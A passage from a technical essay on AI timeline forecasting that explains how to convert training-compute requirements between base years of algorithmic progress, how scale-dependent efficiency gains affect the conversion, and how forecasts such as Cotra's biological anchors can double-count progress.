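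The choice of base year changes the ratio between two estimates if they need different rates of algorithmic progress, for example because one defines its target by text prediction and the other by economic tasks. With rates of 4.5-fold a year for the first estimate and threefold for the second, moving the base year from 2023 to 2026 changes their ratio by a factor of 3.4. Part of the apparent disagreement would depend on an arbitrary choice of year.

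Comparing a requirement with the compute available in 2026 still requires a 2026 figure. It is clearer to convert to 2023 first, then from 2023 to 2026 in a separate step with its own rate and error. If the standard deviation of r is 0.2 for the first three years and 0.55 for the next three, and the errors are independent, the total error is about 1.8 OOM, almost all of it from the second step.

### Limits on total progress

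Exponential progress can't continue forever, so some forecasts include a cap. The Direct Approach model from Epoch AI uses a saturating function:

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − exp(−v/l))

Here v is the multiplier that uninterrupted progress would give and l is the largest multiplier possible. When one is much larger than the other, the function is almost equal to the smaller one. The distribution of l has a median of 5.2 OOM and implies an 80% interval from about 2.2 to 12 OOM.

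| Uncapped factor | With a limit of 2 OOM | With a limit of 3 OOM | With a limit of 5.2 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (threefold a year for 3 years) | 24 | 27 | 27 |
| 729 (threefold a year for 6 years) | 100 | 518 | 727 |
| 1,000 (tenfold a year for 3 years) | 100 | 632 | 997 |
| 1,000,000 (tenfold a year for 6 years) | 100 | 1,000 | 158,000 |

At the median limit, the cap matters only when the rate is fast and the gap is long. It also takes effect quite suddenly. It removes only 5% of the gain when v is a tenth of the limit, but 37% when v equals the limit. At threefold a year, v grows tenfold in about two years. A forecaster who expects a long, gradual slowdown should lower r over time instead of relying on the cap.

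The cap also needs a starting year, c. The factor between years a and b is the capped multiplier from c to b divided by the capped multiplier from c to a. Suppose the limit is 3 OOM (a factor of 1,000) from 2020 and the rate is tenfold a year. The factor from 2020 to 2023 is 632, which leaves only 1.6 for 2023 to 2026. Restarting the cap in 2023 would give 632 again, for a total of about 400,000, far above the limit of 1,000.

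The variance formula no longer holds when the cap is uncertain, because a cap can only reduce the conversion factor. The forecaster then has to simulate the conversion by repeatedly drawing a requirement, a rate and a cap, and applying the conversion formula to each set.

### Converting a mixture

Cotra gave the six biological anchors different halving times and limits, so the correct order is to convert each anchor at its own rate, apply its own limit, and then recombine the results with the original weights. In a simulation, each run picks an anchor with probability equal to its weight and then draws that anchor's requirement, rate and limit.

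If all the anchors have the same rate and no limits, the order doesn't matter, because the whole mixture moves down and keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale. The original halving times differ between anchors, so three years of progress lowers the lifetime anchor by 0.26 OOM, the short-horizon and genome anchors by 0.30, and the other three by 0.45. This moves the high anchors closer to the low ones by less than 0.2 OOM. By 2100, however, the distance between the lifetime and evolution medians shrinks from 13 OOM to 10.

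A hypothetical example shows why a single average rate can be misleading. Suppose half the probability is centred on 10^30 FLOP and half on 10^34, each with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. Over three years, the requirement stays the same in the lower half and falls tenfold a year in the upper half. The correct result has centres at 10^30 and 10^31, so the two humps merge into one. Applying the average rate of 0.5 OOM a year to both halves instead gives centres at 10^28.5 and 10^32.5. The overall median is 10^30.5 either way, but the probability of a requirement below 10^29 is 9% in the correct result and 35% with the average rate, which would seriously overstate the chance of early arrival.

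Using one measured rate for every anchor, such as threefold a year, avoids this problem only while the anchors are far from their limits. At that rate, the short-horizon anchor would reach its limit of 2 OOM after about four years, while the evolution anchor could continue for more than ten.

The 10% probability that every anchor is too low needs separate treatment because it has no rate. Cotra represented it with a dummy distribution whose position is arbitrary, so this 10% of the probability should stay above the other anchors. It still counts toward the overall median.

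The conversion also lowers Cotra's lower cutoff, from 10^23 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP with 2023 algorithms if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. A forecaster could raise the cutoff again because companies had made much larger runs by 2023 without producing transformative AI. But that would be an update on new evidence, and keeping it separate from the change of units shows how much each one moves the estimate.

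## Checking whether one factor holds at every training scale

Dividing a requirement by 27 assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in a run of 10^18 FLOP as in one of 10^35. Researchers can measure savings only in completed runs, and most training requirements are much larger than those runs. Some of the largest savings seem to grow with the size of the run, while others shrink.

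### Parallel and diverging curves

When developers train a family of models with more and more compute, the loss usually falls along a power law:

L − E = a × C^(−α)

L is the loss and E is its irreducible part, as in the Chinchilla law, and C is training compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. Plotting L − E against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

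If an old and a new method have the same α, their lines are parallel. The horizontal distance between them is the saving in compute, and it is the same everywhere, so one factor is enough. If the exponents differ, the saving depends on scale:

saving = constant × C^s, where s = 1 − α_old/α_new

C is the compute the old method would need, and s is how many orders of magnitude the saving grows by each time C rises tenfold.

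In this invented example, the old method has an α of 0.08, and each of three new methods saves exactly tenfold at 10^22 FLOP.

| New method | α | s | Saving at 10^17 | At 10^22 | At 10^26 | At 10^30 | At 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.08 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Steeper | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 63 | 400 | 6,300 |
| Shallower | 0.064 | −0.25 | 180 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

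Someone who tested the steeper method at 10^17 FLOP would conclude that it was useless. Measuring it at 10^22 FLOP and applying the result to a requirement of 10^36 FLOP would give 10^35 FLOP instead of the correct 1.6 × 10^32. The shallower method stops helping at 10^26 FLOP. Developers would go back to the old method beyond that point, so the factor between two years' best methods shouldn't fall below 1.

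### From LSTMs to Transformers

The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. They set out to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Each experiment replaced one modern component of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Changing where the network rescales its internal numbers saved the most, reducing compute by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimizer reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, and rotary encoding, a way of representing word order, by 1.44. A newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

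These compute savings don't multiply. Reverting four components together raised the compute requirement only 1.33-fold, although multiplying the separate results implied 3.55-fold. The team attributes this to old components working better together, so that putting one in a modern model causes an extra loss of efficiency. A forecaster who multiplies published gains to get a conversion factor will therefore tend to overestimate it.

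The small components couldn't add up to 22,000, so the team compared whole families of models, with roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. One family used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. The fitted values of α were 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a bigger run. These exponents give an s of 0.28, so the saving almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

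The other scale-dependent change was the balance between model size and data. In 2020, before Chinchilla, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. By the MIT team's formula, their rule and Chinchilla's are about equally good near 10^20 FLOP, but Chinchilla's cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team uses as the typical scale of 2023.

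At that scale the estimated total is 3,360-fold: 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 from the better balance, and 2.6 from everything else. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. (An earlier version of the paper had a total of 6,930, which Tadepalli quotes.)

The extrapolation is the weak point. According to Epoch AI's review, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the team extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude. In the team's sensitivity test, changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485 to 35,860. The finding that Transformers have a steeper curve than LSTMs seems solid, but the size of the gain at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain, and these fits provide very little evidence about 10^35 FLOP.

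The Kaplan rule is itself an example of a failed extrapolation, and later researchers traced its error partly to the small models behind it. Extending the MIT formula to 10^35 FLOP gives a saving of about 3.6 million-fold from the better balance of model size and data alone, but no sensible developer would have followed the old rule that far. OpenAI didn't follow it closely even for GPT-3. At that model's compute, the formula gives an 11-fold saving, while the saving calculated earlier from its actual size and data was threefold. Cotra's data rule was also much closer to Chinchilla's than to Kaplan's, so applying the formula to her requirement would mostly count a saving she had already included.

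### Advances that need a large run

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at small and large scale, while compute-dependent ones help large models a lot but do little for small models or even harm them.

They estimate from earlier publications that the Transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their network for each token, reduced it by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as compute-dependent. They estimate a factor of only about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent.

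They then trained small GPT-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Class | Saving, 50 million parameters | Saving, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
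| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two attention methods became less harmful in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but neither saved any compute. The supposedly scale-independent changes lost about half of their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would help very little in a huge run. However, two model sizes can't establish such a trend, and the runs were short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps needed to train the full-size version to convergence.

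Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. One respondent to his post objects that multi-query attention is meant to reduce the compute needed to run models, so its effect on training loss is irrelevant. The respondent also argues that researchers discovered the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10^19 FLOP or less, about seven orders of magnitude below the frontier runs at the time of the reply, years after those discoveries.

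That second objection matters for conversion. If forecasters could estimate from small runs how fast a saving grows with scale, they could calculate the factor for a large requirement, and the growth would be harmless. The published fits don't yet allow this with any confidence.

### Byrnes's reading and the replies

Steven Byrnes takes the MIT results further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that the field switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except the size of training runs. Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by a factor of N at 2018 scale and by 10N at 2025 scale. A study in the style of Ho and colleagues would then report tenfold algorithmic progress between 2018 and 2025, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

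The MIT team similarly points out that the measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the reference method. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs is a serious problem for a conversion from 2020 to 2023. The methods of both years were Transformers, so the advantage should cancel out, but it may still be inflating the threefold annual rate, which comes from data that begin in 2012.

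Byrnes guesses that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and good settings for it. A tenfold improvement would be about 30% a year, or 2.2-fold over three years. Multiplying that by the 3.7-fold saving from Chinchilla gives about 8-fold, compared with 27-fold at a rate of threefold a year. His guess also excludes better data, which he treats separately and considers important.

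As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold fall in cost into roughly sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better and eightfold from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

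Several replies dispute how much Byrnes leaves out. One lists more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that the MIT team never tested. A member of that team answered that the paper deliberately stops in 2023 and so excludes those methods. This makes Byrnes's low figure less convincing for 2023 to 2026 than for the three years before.

In another reply, a commenter defends the original statistical method. Ho and colleagues' data included many Transformers from after 2018, with different dates and sizes. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should in principle have shown no progress. The commenter concedes that the results are very noisy because later models also tended to have bigger training runs.

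Some evidence also points to fast progress at a fixed, small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger training runs can't explain this, because the target stays the same. Training time isn't the same as FLOP, so some of the gain may come from using chips more fully. Even so, the result suggests that Byrnes's 30% is on the low side.

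### Newer evidence on individual methods

The MIT team treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but other work suggests the saving grows. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law in which the advantage over ordinary models increases with compute, and predicts a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its network. A commenter on the MIT team's summary post, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reads another set of experiments as showing a threefold advantage when the model activates 1/8 of its network and a sixfold advantage at 1/32. Mixture-of-experts models need more data per active parameter, so a comparison that trains both designs on the same data will miss part of the saving. Much of this evidence concerns designs with many small experts, which matter more for a conversion to 2026 than for one to 2023.

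**Optimizers.** The saving reported for Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, can depend on how well the AdamW baseline is tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) attributes some claims of a twofold speed-up to a badly tuned baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds a gain of only about 10% with careful tuning for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon keeps a gain of 20% to 30%, and this gain increases with longer training.

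*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes an earlier finding that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that its advantage grows with batch size, and very large runs use large batches. The sign of s for optimizers is therefore unclear.

Strict data filtering can help a small training run but harm a large one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested a popular filter that keeps about 10% of a pool of web data. The filtered data gave better results at low compute, but its advantage shrank as compute grew and eventually reversed, because training repeated the same few examples. A larger pool would probably delay the reversal. A run of 10^30 FLOP or more would need so much data that strict filtering might not be possible.

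**Reinforcement learning.** Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably works better at scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But Forethought found no study that measures how the saving changes with compute.

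### Why the trend may not continue

Cunningham and colleagues accept that a constant multiplier is the wrong model. They offer an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In this model, improving A beyond T doesn't raise capability unless T also increases.

In their model, once T is larger than A, capability is A × T, and a constant conversion factor works again. The saving stops growing once the run is large enough to use the algorithm fully. If real methods behave like this, extending a steep slope from 10^22 to 10^35 would greatly exaggerate the conversion factor.

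They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were trying to improve large runs. By the same reasoning, the methods of 2023 suited the runs of that year, and nobody selected them for performance at 10^35 FLOP. Forethought adds that a future scale-up to 10^32 FLOP might let researchers find useful algorithms that nobody can find today. This possibility matters more for forecasting later progress than for converting between two past years.

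### Which way the factor could be wrong

The table compares a factor measured on existing runs with the factor that would apply to a requirement of 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP.

| Type of innovation | How the saving seems to change with scale | Measured factor at 10^30 to 10^36 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | Grows | Too small, but irrelevant if the base year is 2020 or later |
| Model-to-data balance | Grows above 10^20 | Too small, if the requirement assumed the old balance |
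| Mixture-of-experts | Probably grows | Too small |
| Normalization, rotary encoding and similar | Roughly constant, perhaps shrinking | About right or too large |
| Optimizers | Mixed evidence | Unclear |
| Strict data filtering | Shrinks, may reverse | Too large |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably grows, but nobody has measured it | Probably too small |

Small differences in slope matter over large changes in scale. The MIT team treats the early and modern Transformers as having practically the same exponent, which is reasonable within the range of its experiments. But the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, give an s of about 0.04, which would roughly triple the compute saving over 12 orders of magnitude.

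### Reporting a range

A forecaster can include this uncertainty by adding one term to the conversion. If F₀ is the factor at a measured scale C₀, the factor for a requirement T is

F(T) = F₀ × (T/C₀)^s

with a minimum of 1. Setting s to zero gives the ordinary conversion. Running s from −0.1 to +0.1 seems a sensible test for changes between 2020 and 2023. This range is a judgement: it comfortably includes the 0.04 between the two Transformers, but it excludes the 0.28 for replacing LSTMs, since that change came before 2020. The examples below use a factor of 27 and take 10^23 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-3, as C₀.

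| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | Factor if s = −0.1 | Factor if s = 0 | Factor if s = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 5.4 | 27 | 135 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 2.7 | 27 | 270 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 1.4 | 27 | 540 |

A requirement of 10^33 FLOP would thus become 3.7 × 10^31 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a range from 3.7 × 10^30 to 3.7 × 10^32. If 0.1 is one standard deviation of s, the uncertainty in s adds an error of 1 OOM here, more than the 0.6 OOM from the uncertain annual rate in the earlier worked example.

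If s isn't zero, converting estimates from one year to another also multiplies the distance between them, in orders of magnitude, by 1 − s. Cotra's range of 22 orders of magnitude would shrink to about 20 with an s of +0.1 and widen to about 24 with −0.1, ignoring the minimum factor of 1. Estimates from two forecasters who both used 2020 algorithms would move slightly closer together or further apart, which can't happen with a single factor.

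The central figure should still use s = 0, because some evidence suggests a positive slope and some a negative one, and nobody has measured a slope near 10^30. The range for s should be listed with the value of C₀, on a separate line from the range for the annual rate, so that a reader with better scaling data can replace the range for s without redoing the one for the annual rate.

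## Finding and removing double-counted progress

A forecast counts some algorithmic progress twice, or leaves some out, if its compute requirement and its progress multiplier start from different years. Forecasters can test for this by changing the base year, which can't change the date a consistent forecast predicts.

### A test that should leave the date unchanged

Let C(t) be the physical compute a developer can afford in year t, and T_a the requirement with the algorithms of year a. A_a(t) is the efficiency of year-t algorithms relative to year a, so it equals 1 when t = a. TAI becomes affordable when

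C(t) × A_a(t) > T_a

To restate the forecast in the algorithms of year b, divide the requirement by A_a(b), the progress between the two years. The multiplier must now equal 1 in year b, so divide it by the same number:

C(t) × A_a(t) / A_a(b) > T_a / A_a(b)

A_a(b) cancels, so the inequality holds in the same years as before, whether progress speeds up, slows down or reaches a cap. If the saving depends on the size of the run, the conversion is a function of compute instead of a constant factor. Applying it to both sides still doesn't change which side is larger, as long as the function rises with compute.

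The test has three steps:

1. Convert the requirement from its own stated base year to a new year.
2. Reset the multiplier so that it equals 1 in the new year.
3. Recalculate the date without changing anything else.

If the conversion changes the forecast date, the requirement and the multiplier had different base years. Each one has to be converted from its own labeled base year. Simply dividing both sides by 27 won't reveal a mismatch, because the 27 cancels even in a faulty model.

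In this invented example, a developer can afford 10^25 physical FLOP in 2023, and the requirement is 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Algorithms improve threefold a year, and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten reports.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms assumed | Multiplier equals 1 in | Effective compute in 2023 | Remaining gap | TAI affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
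| 10^32 | 2020 | 2020 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.6 OOM | Mid-2028 |
| 3.7 × 10^30 | 2023 | 2023 | 10^25 | 5.6 OOM | Mid-2028 |
| 3.7 × 10^30 | 2023 | 2020 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 4.1 OOM | Early 2027 |
| 10^32 | 2020 | 2023 | 10^25 | 7.0 OOM | Late 2029 |

The date can also move because the forecaster changed an assumption along with the unit. Suppose a model uses Davidson's rate of 1.3-fold a year, and someone converts its requirement from 2020 to 2023 at the measured threefold rate. The requirement now reflects fast progress over those years, while the original forecast reflected slow progress. It is better to first rerun the model in its old base year with the threefold rate in the multiplier, then use the resulting date as the reference for the test.

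If each simulated run draws its own rate of progress, the conversion has to use the same draw. Suppose a forecaster converts a 2020 requirement to 2023, saves the resulting distribution, and then draws fresh rates for the years after 2023. For an arrival in 2030, an error in a single draw would build up over ten years. With two draws, one error builds up over three years and an unrelated one over seven, so they partly cancel. If the rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM a year, its contribution to the forecast's standard deviation falls from 2 OOM to about 1.5, and the forecast looks more certain than it should. Separate draws are reasonable if the forecaster has separate evidence about past and future rates, but the narrower range then comes from that evidence rather than the conversion.

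### A 2023 requirement with a 2020 multiplier

The example's early-2027 date comes from combining a 2023 requirement with a multiplier that starts in 2020. The requirement already includes the progress made from 2020 to 2023, and the multiplier counts it again in the available compute. At threefold progress a year, this overstates effective compute by a factor of 27, or 1.43 OOM. Effective compute grows by 1.03 OOM a year, so the forecast date is about 1.4 years too early. Combining a 2020 requirement with a multiplier that starts in 2023 would make it about 1.4 years too late.

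More generally, if algorithms improve m-fold a year and effective compute grows g-fold,

error in years = years of mismatch × log(m) / log(g)

The ratio of logarithms is the share of growth that comes from algorithms. Here it is 46%, so each year of mismatch moves the date by about five and a half months. With the rates that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra and Davidson, 1.3-fold for algorithms and 3.6-fold overall, the share is 20%, and a three-year mismatch moves the date by about seven months. If physical compute stopped growing, the same mismatch would move it by the full three years.

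The quickest check is to calculate the multiplier for the requirement's base year. It should be 1, and any other value is the size of the error. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has a stated base year of 2023, but its multiplier for that year is about 2.3. At the growth rate in the example, this would move the date by about four months, which is trivial compared with the forecast's 80% range of 2025 to 2084.

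The requirement assumes 2022 algorithms, so the fix is to relabel it as a 2022 figure rather than restart the multiplier. The wrong label distorts results when someone enters the requirement in another model as a 2023 figure.

### The Chinchilla data rule and a rate that includes it

Chinchilla's scaling law can affect both a forecast's compute requirement and its rate of algorithmic progress. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra accepts Chinchilla's exponent of 1, instead of 0.8, for how training data scales with parameter count in her neural-network anchors.

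This raises the anchors' compute requirements. In a LessWrong forum discussion of DeepMind's paper *Training compute-optimal large language models*, one participant calculates that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times as much compute as Cotra's rule implied (100,000^0.2 = 10).

Under Chinchilla scaling, existing model sizes also need more data, so the full increase can be larger. A comment on Cotra's update lists her median data requirement as 22 trillion data points. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6,000 trillion tokens, or 270 times as much. If the old figure is instead calculated with the K of 1,700 from Cotra's worked example, the increase is only about ninefold.

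Chinchilla reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance, but it raises the anchors' compute requirement. According to the LessWrong discussion, this is because the anchors fix the size of the model, while measurements of algorithmic progress fix its performance. With the size fixed, a better data rule means training the same model for longer, which produces a better model but uses more compute. A participant suggests that the anchors should respond by assuming fewer parameters, since each parameter now contributes more to performance.

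A forecaster double-counts progress by recalculating an anchor with Chinchilla's rule and then dividing by a factor that includes Chinchilla's saving. The recalculated run already has the better balance between model size and data, so it can't gain that saving again. Suppose the new rule raises a requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP. Dividing by the full factor of 27 gives 1.1 × 10^34 FLOP. If Chinchilla accounts for a factor of 3.7 within the 27, the forecaster should divide by only the remaining 7.3, which gives 4.1 × 10^34 FLOP. At the growth rate in the example, the difference amounts to about half a year.

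A study's equation usually shows whether its published rate includes Chinchilla's saving from a better balance of parameters and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only total training compute, so its measure of algorithmic progress includes any gain from a better balance. Ho and colleagues enter parameters and data separately, so their equation should attribute a better balance to those two inputs and leave most of the saving out of the rate. Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate excludes the saving by design.

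There are two consistent ways to do the conversion:

- Keep Cotra's original requirement and data rule, and use a factor that includes Chinchilla.
- Recalculate the requirement with Chinchilla's rule, and use a factor that excludes it.

Keeping the original estimate is safer, because recalculating it also means deciding again how large the model needs to be. Keeping it still overcounts progress slightly, since Cotra's rule was already fairly close to Chinchilla's.

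### Physical FLOP compared with older effective FLOP

Readers often judge a requirement by comparing it with the largest recent training run. The run is measured in physical FLOP, while the requirement assumes the algorithms of an earlier year, so the comparison leaves out all algorithmic progress since that year.

In its summary of biological anchors, Epoch AI compares the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP with the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train PaLM in 2022, and puts the gap at 17 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, matching PaLM's training run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gap is closer to 16. The correction doesn't affect Epoch AI's point, which was only that 10^41 FLOP is enormous.

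With a lower requirement and a newer model, the same omission can change the conclusion. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 600 times less than Kokotajlo's requirement of 3 × 10^29. But his figure assumes 2020 algorithms, so comparing the two directly ignores five years of algorithmic progress. At threefold progress a year, Grok 4's run is equivalent to 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is short of the requirement by a factor of 2.5. At twofold a year it would be short by a factor of 19, and at sixfold it would exceed the requirement by a factor of 13.

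The fix is to apply the progress since the base year only once, either by multiplying the run's compute by it or by dividing the requirement by it. Doing both would square the factor, in this case from 243 to about 59,000.

### Past failures as evidence against low requirements

No training run so far has produced TAI, which is evidence against compute requirements that developers have already met. But a 2020 run shows only what its compute could do with 2020 algorithms, so the compute used in past runs also needs to be converted to the base year.

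Cotra used AlphaStar's run as evidence against low requirements, and also gave less weight in the final mixture to anchors that had put a lot of probability on the values it excluded. Her requirement and her evidence both have a base year of about 2020, so she didn't need to convert either.

Her reasoning was partly economic. AlphaStar's run cost about $1 million, and companies could have paid for a much larger one if they had expected a big profit. The evidence therefore includes the runs developers could have afforded as well as the runs they made. A forecaster who extends the argument to later years should convert both.

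Suppose a forecaster in 2026 updates Cotra's distribution because a training run of 10^27 physical FLOP did not produce TAI. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that run was equivalent to 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 70 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. Without the conversion, the forecaster would treat that median as untested, leave too much probability on low requirements, and predict TAI too early.

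Applying old runs to a newer requirement has the opposite effect. Epoch AI defines its requirement with 2023 algorithms but updates it on eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, with no stated conversion. It treats the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely as runs grow. If a requirement T means that runs of size T would produce TAI about once a year, then

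chance of no TAI so far = exp(−Σ yᵢ × (Cᵢ/T)^0.3)

where yᵢ is the number of years developers spent at each run size Cᵢ. For a requirement of 10^27 FLOP, this gives 68%. The dates of the runs aren't part of the specification, but the three periods would fit 2012 to 2023. If the middle runs date from about 2021 and the smallest from about 2016, converting them at threefold a year raises the result to 73%.

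Epoch AI's shortcut therefore gives the old failures slightly too much weight. The error is small because about two thirds of the evidence comes from the 10^25 run, which dates from about 2023 and needs no conversion. A strict cutoff would be more sensitive.

A forecaster can also count the same failure twice. Davidson started from Cotra's distribution, which already accounts for AlphaStar, so anyone updating his requirement should use only evidence since July 2020.

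### The same number under a new year

The date test assumes that the labels are right. If a forecaster relabels a 2020 requirement as a 2023 one without converting it, and starts the multiplier in 2023, the labels agree. The date then stays the same under any change of base year, even though the calculation leaves out three years of progress.

Estimates based on the brain are especially prone to this. Suppose one researcher in 1980 and another in 2020 both estimated the brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a transformative model would need to match it. They would get the same requirement, but the first would be labeled "1980 algorithms" and the second "2020 algorithms". Together, the two figures would imply that algorithms hadn't improved in 40 years. Even with a halving time of 2.5 years, the compute needed should have fallen about 65,000-fold, so at least one of the figures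 would have to be badly wrong.

#### Cotra's adjustment

Cotra addresses this by comparing the architectures of 2020 with the brain. She found that human-designed machines tend to be two to three orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than their natural counterparts. She also compared AI models with animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, for instance, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed roughly as sophisticated as a bee. However, a transformative model wouldn't need all the abilities an animal needs to survive, which lowers the compute requirement.

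Cotra chose a penalty of one order of magnitude, with a wide range around it. A researcher making the same comparisons in 1980 would presumably have found the machines much less impressive and chosen a larger penalty. This would correctly have made the 1980 requirement higher than the 2020 one.

This answers the objection only if the penalty shrinks at the right speed each time someone repeats the estimate. A change of one order of magnitude in the model's FLOP per subjective second changes the training requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude. If all progress at threefold a year acted through this penalty, the penalty would have to fall by 0.8 orders of magnitude in three years, from 10 to about 1.6. By late 2023 it would have disappeared, and the architectures would have been as efficient as the brain. At Davidson's 1.3-fold a year, the penalty would have fallen only to about 6 over the same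 three years.

Nobody can judge the penalty that precisely. Cotra illustrates the difficulty in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* by asking how good mice would be at coding if people had bred them for it over millennia. A researcher repeating the comparisons in 2023 could easily choose a penalty of one order of magnitude again and publish the old requirement under a new year.

Progress could appear elsewhere in the formula, such as in shorter horizons or lower data needs. But the main change to the data rule after 2020 came from Chinchilla, which raised the data requirement. A researcher who repeated the calculation in 2022 with the same penalty and the new rule would have concluded that TAI needed more compute with 2022 algorithms than with 2020 ones.

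The evolution anchor shows the same problem most clearly, because its median of 10^41 FLOP would be the same in 1980, 2020 or 2026.

#### Telling a new estimate from a new label

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's original review of Cotra's report, describes the central step as estimating how much computation it would take to train a brain-like network "right now". This wording makes it easy to forget that the answer is supposed to change every year. A reader can check a later estimate by asking which of its inputs would have been different in the earlier year. If none would, the estimate still has the earlier base year, even if it is labeled with the later one.

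An unchanged estimate can be legitimate if the forecaster has a reason for it. A forecaster might publish 10^35 FLOP in 2020 and again in 2023 after deciding that TAI is harder than it had seemed. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the 2023 estimate is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 27 times the original estimate. If the forecaster still thought TAI was as hard as it seemed in 2020, the second estimate should have been 3.7 × 10^33 FLOP.

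It therefore seems best to keep a brain-based requirement dated to its original year and convert it from there with a measured rate of algorithmic progress. Anyone who repeats the estimate should also publish the converted old figure and explain the difference between the two.

Cotra's update shows how to keep a correction separate from a change of year. She found that her 2020 starting value for computing power per dollar was too low by nearly a factor of ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She raised that value once and left its growth rate alone, apart from a separate adjustment for rising investment in research. Like a wrong base year, the error had carried through to every later year, making each value too low by the same factor. At the growth rate in the earlier example, correcting it makes the date about eleven months earlier. The correction changes only how much compute developers can afford,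 so the requirement should stay the same.

#### The Full Takeoff Model's two labels

The Full Takeoff Model's requirement of 10^36 FLOP seems to have been relabelled, because *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives it a base year of 2020 and the interactive tool gives it a base year of 2022.

The tool's figure could be a correct conversion, because rounding may hide the adjustment. At Davidson's own rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, two years of progress reduce 10^36 to about 6 × 10^35, which is still 10^36 to the nearest order of magnitude. At threefold a year, the converted figure would be 1.1 × 10^35, and rounding couldn't hide the difference.

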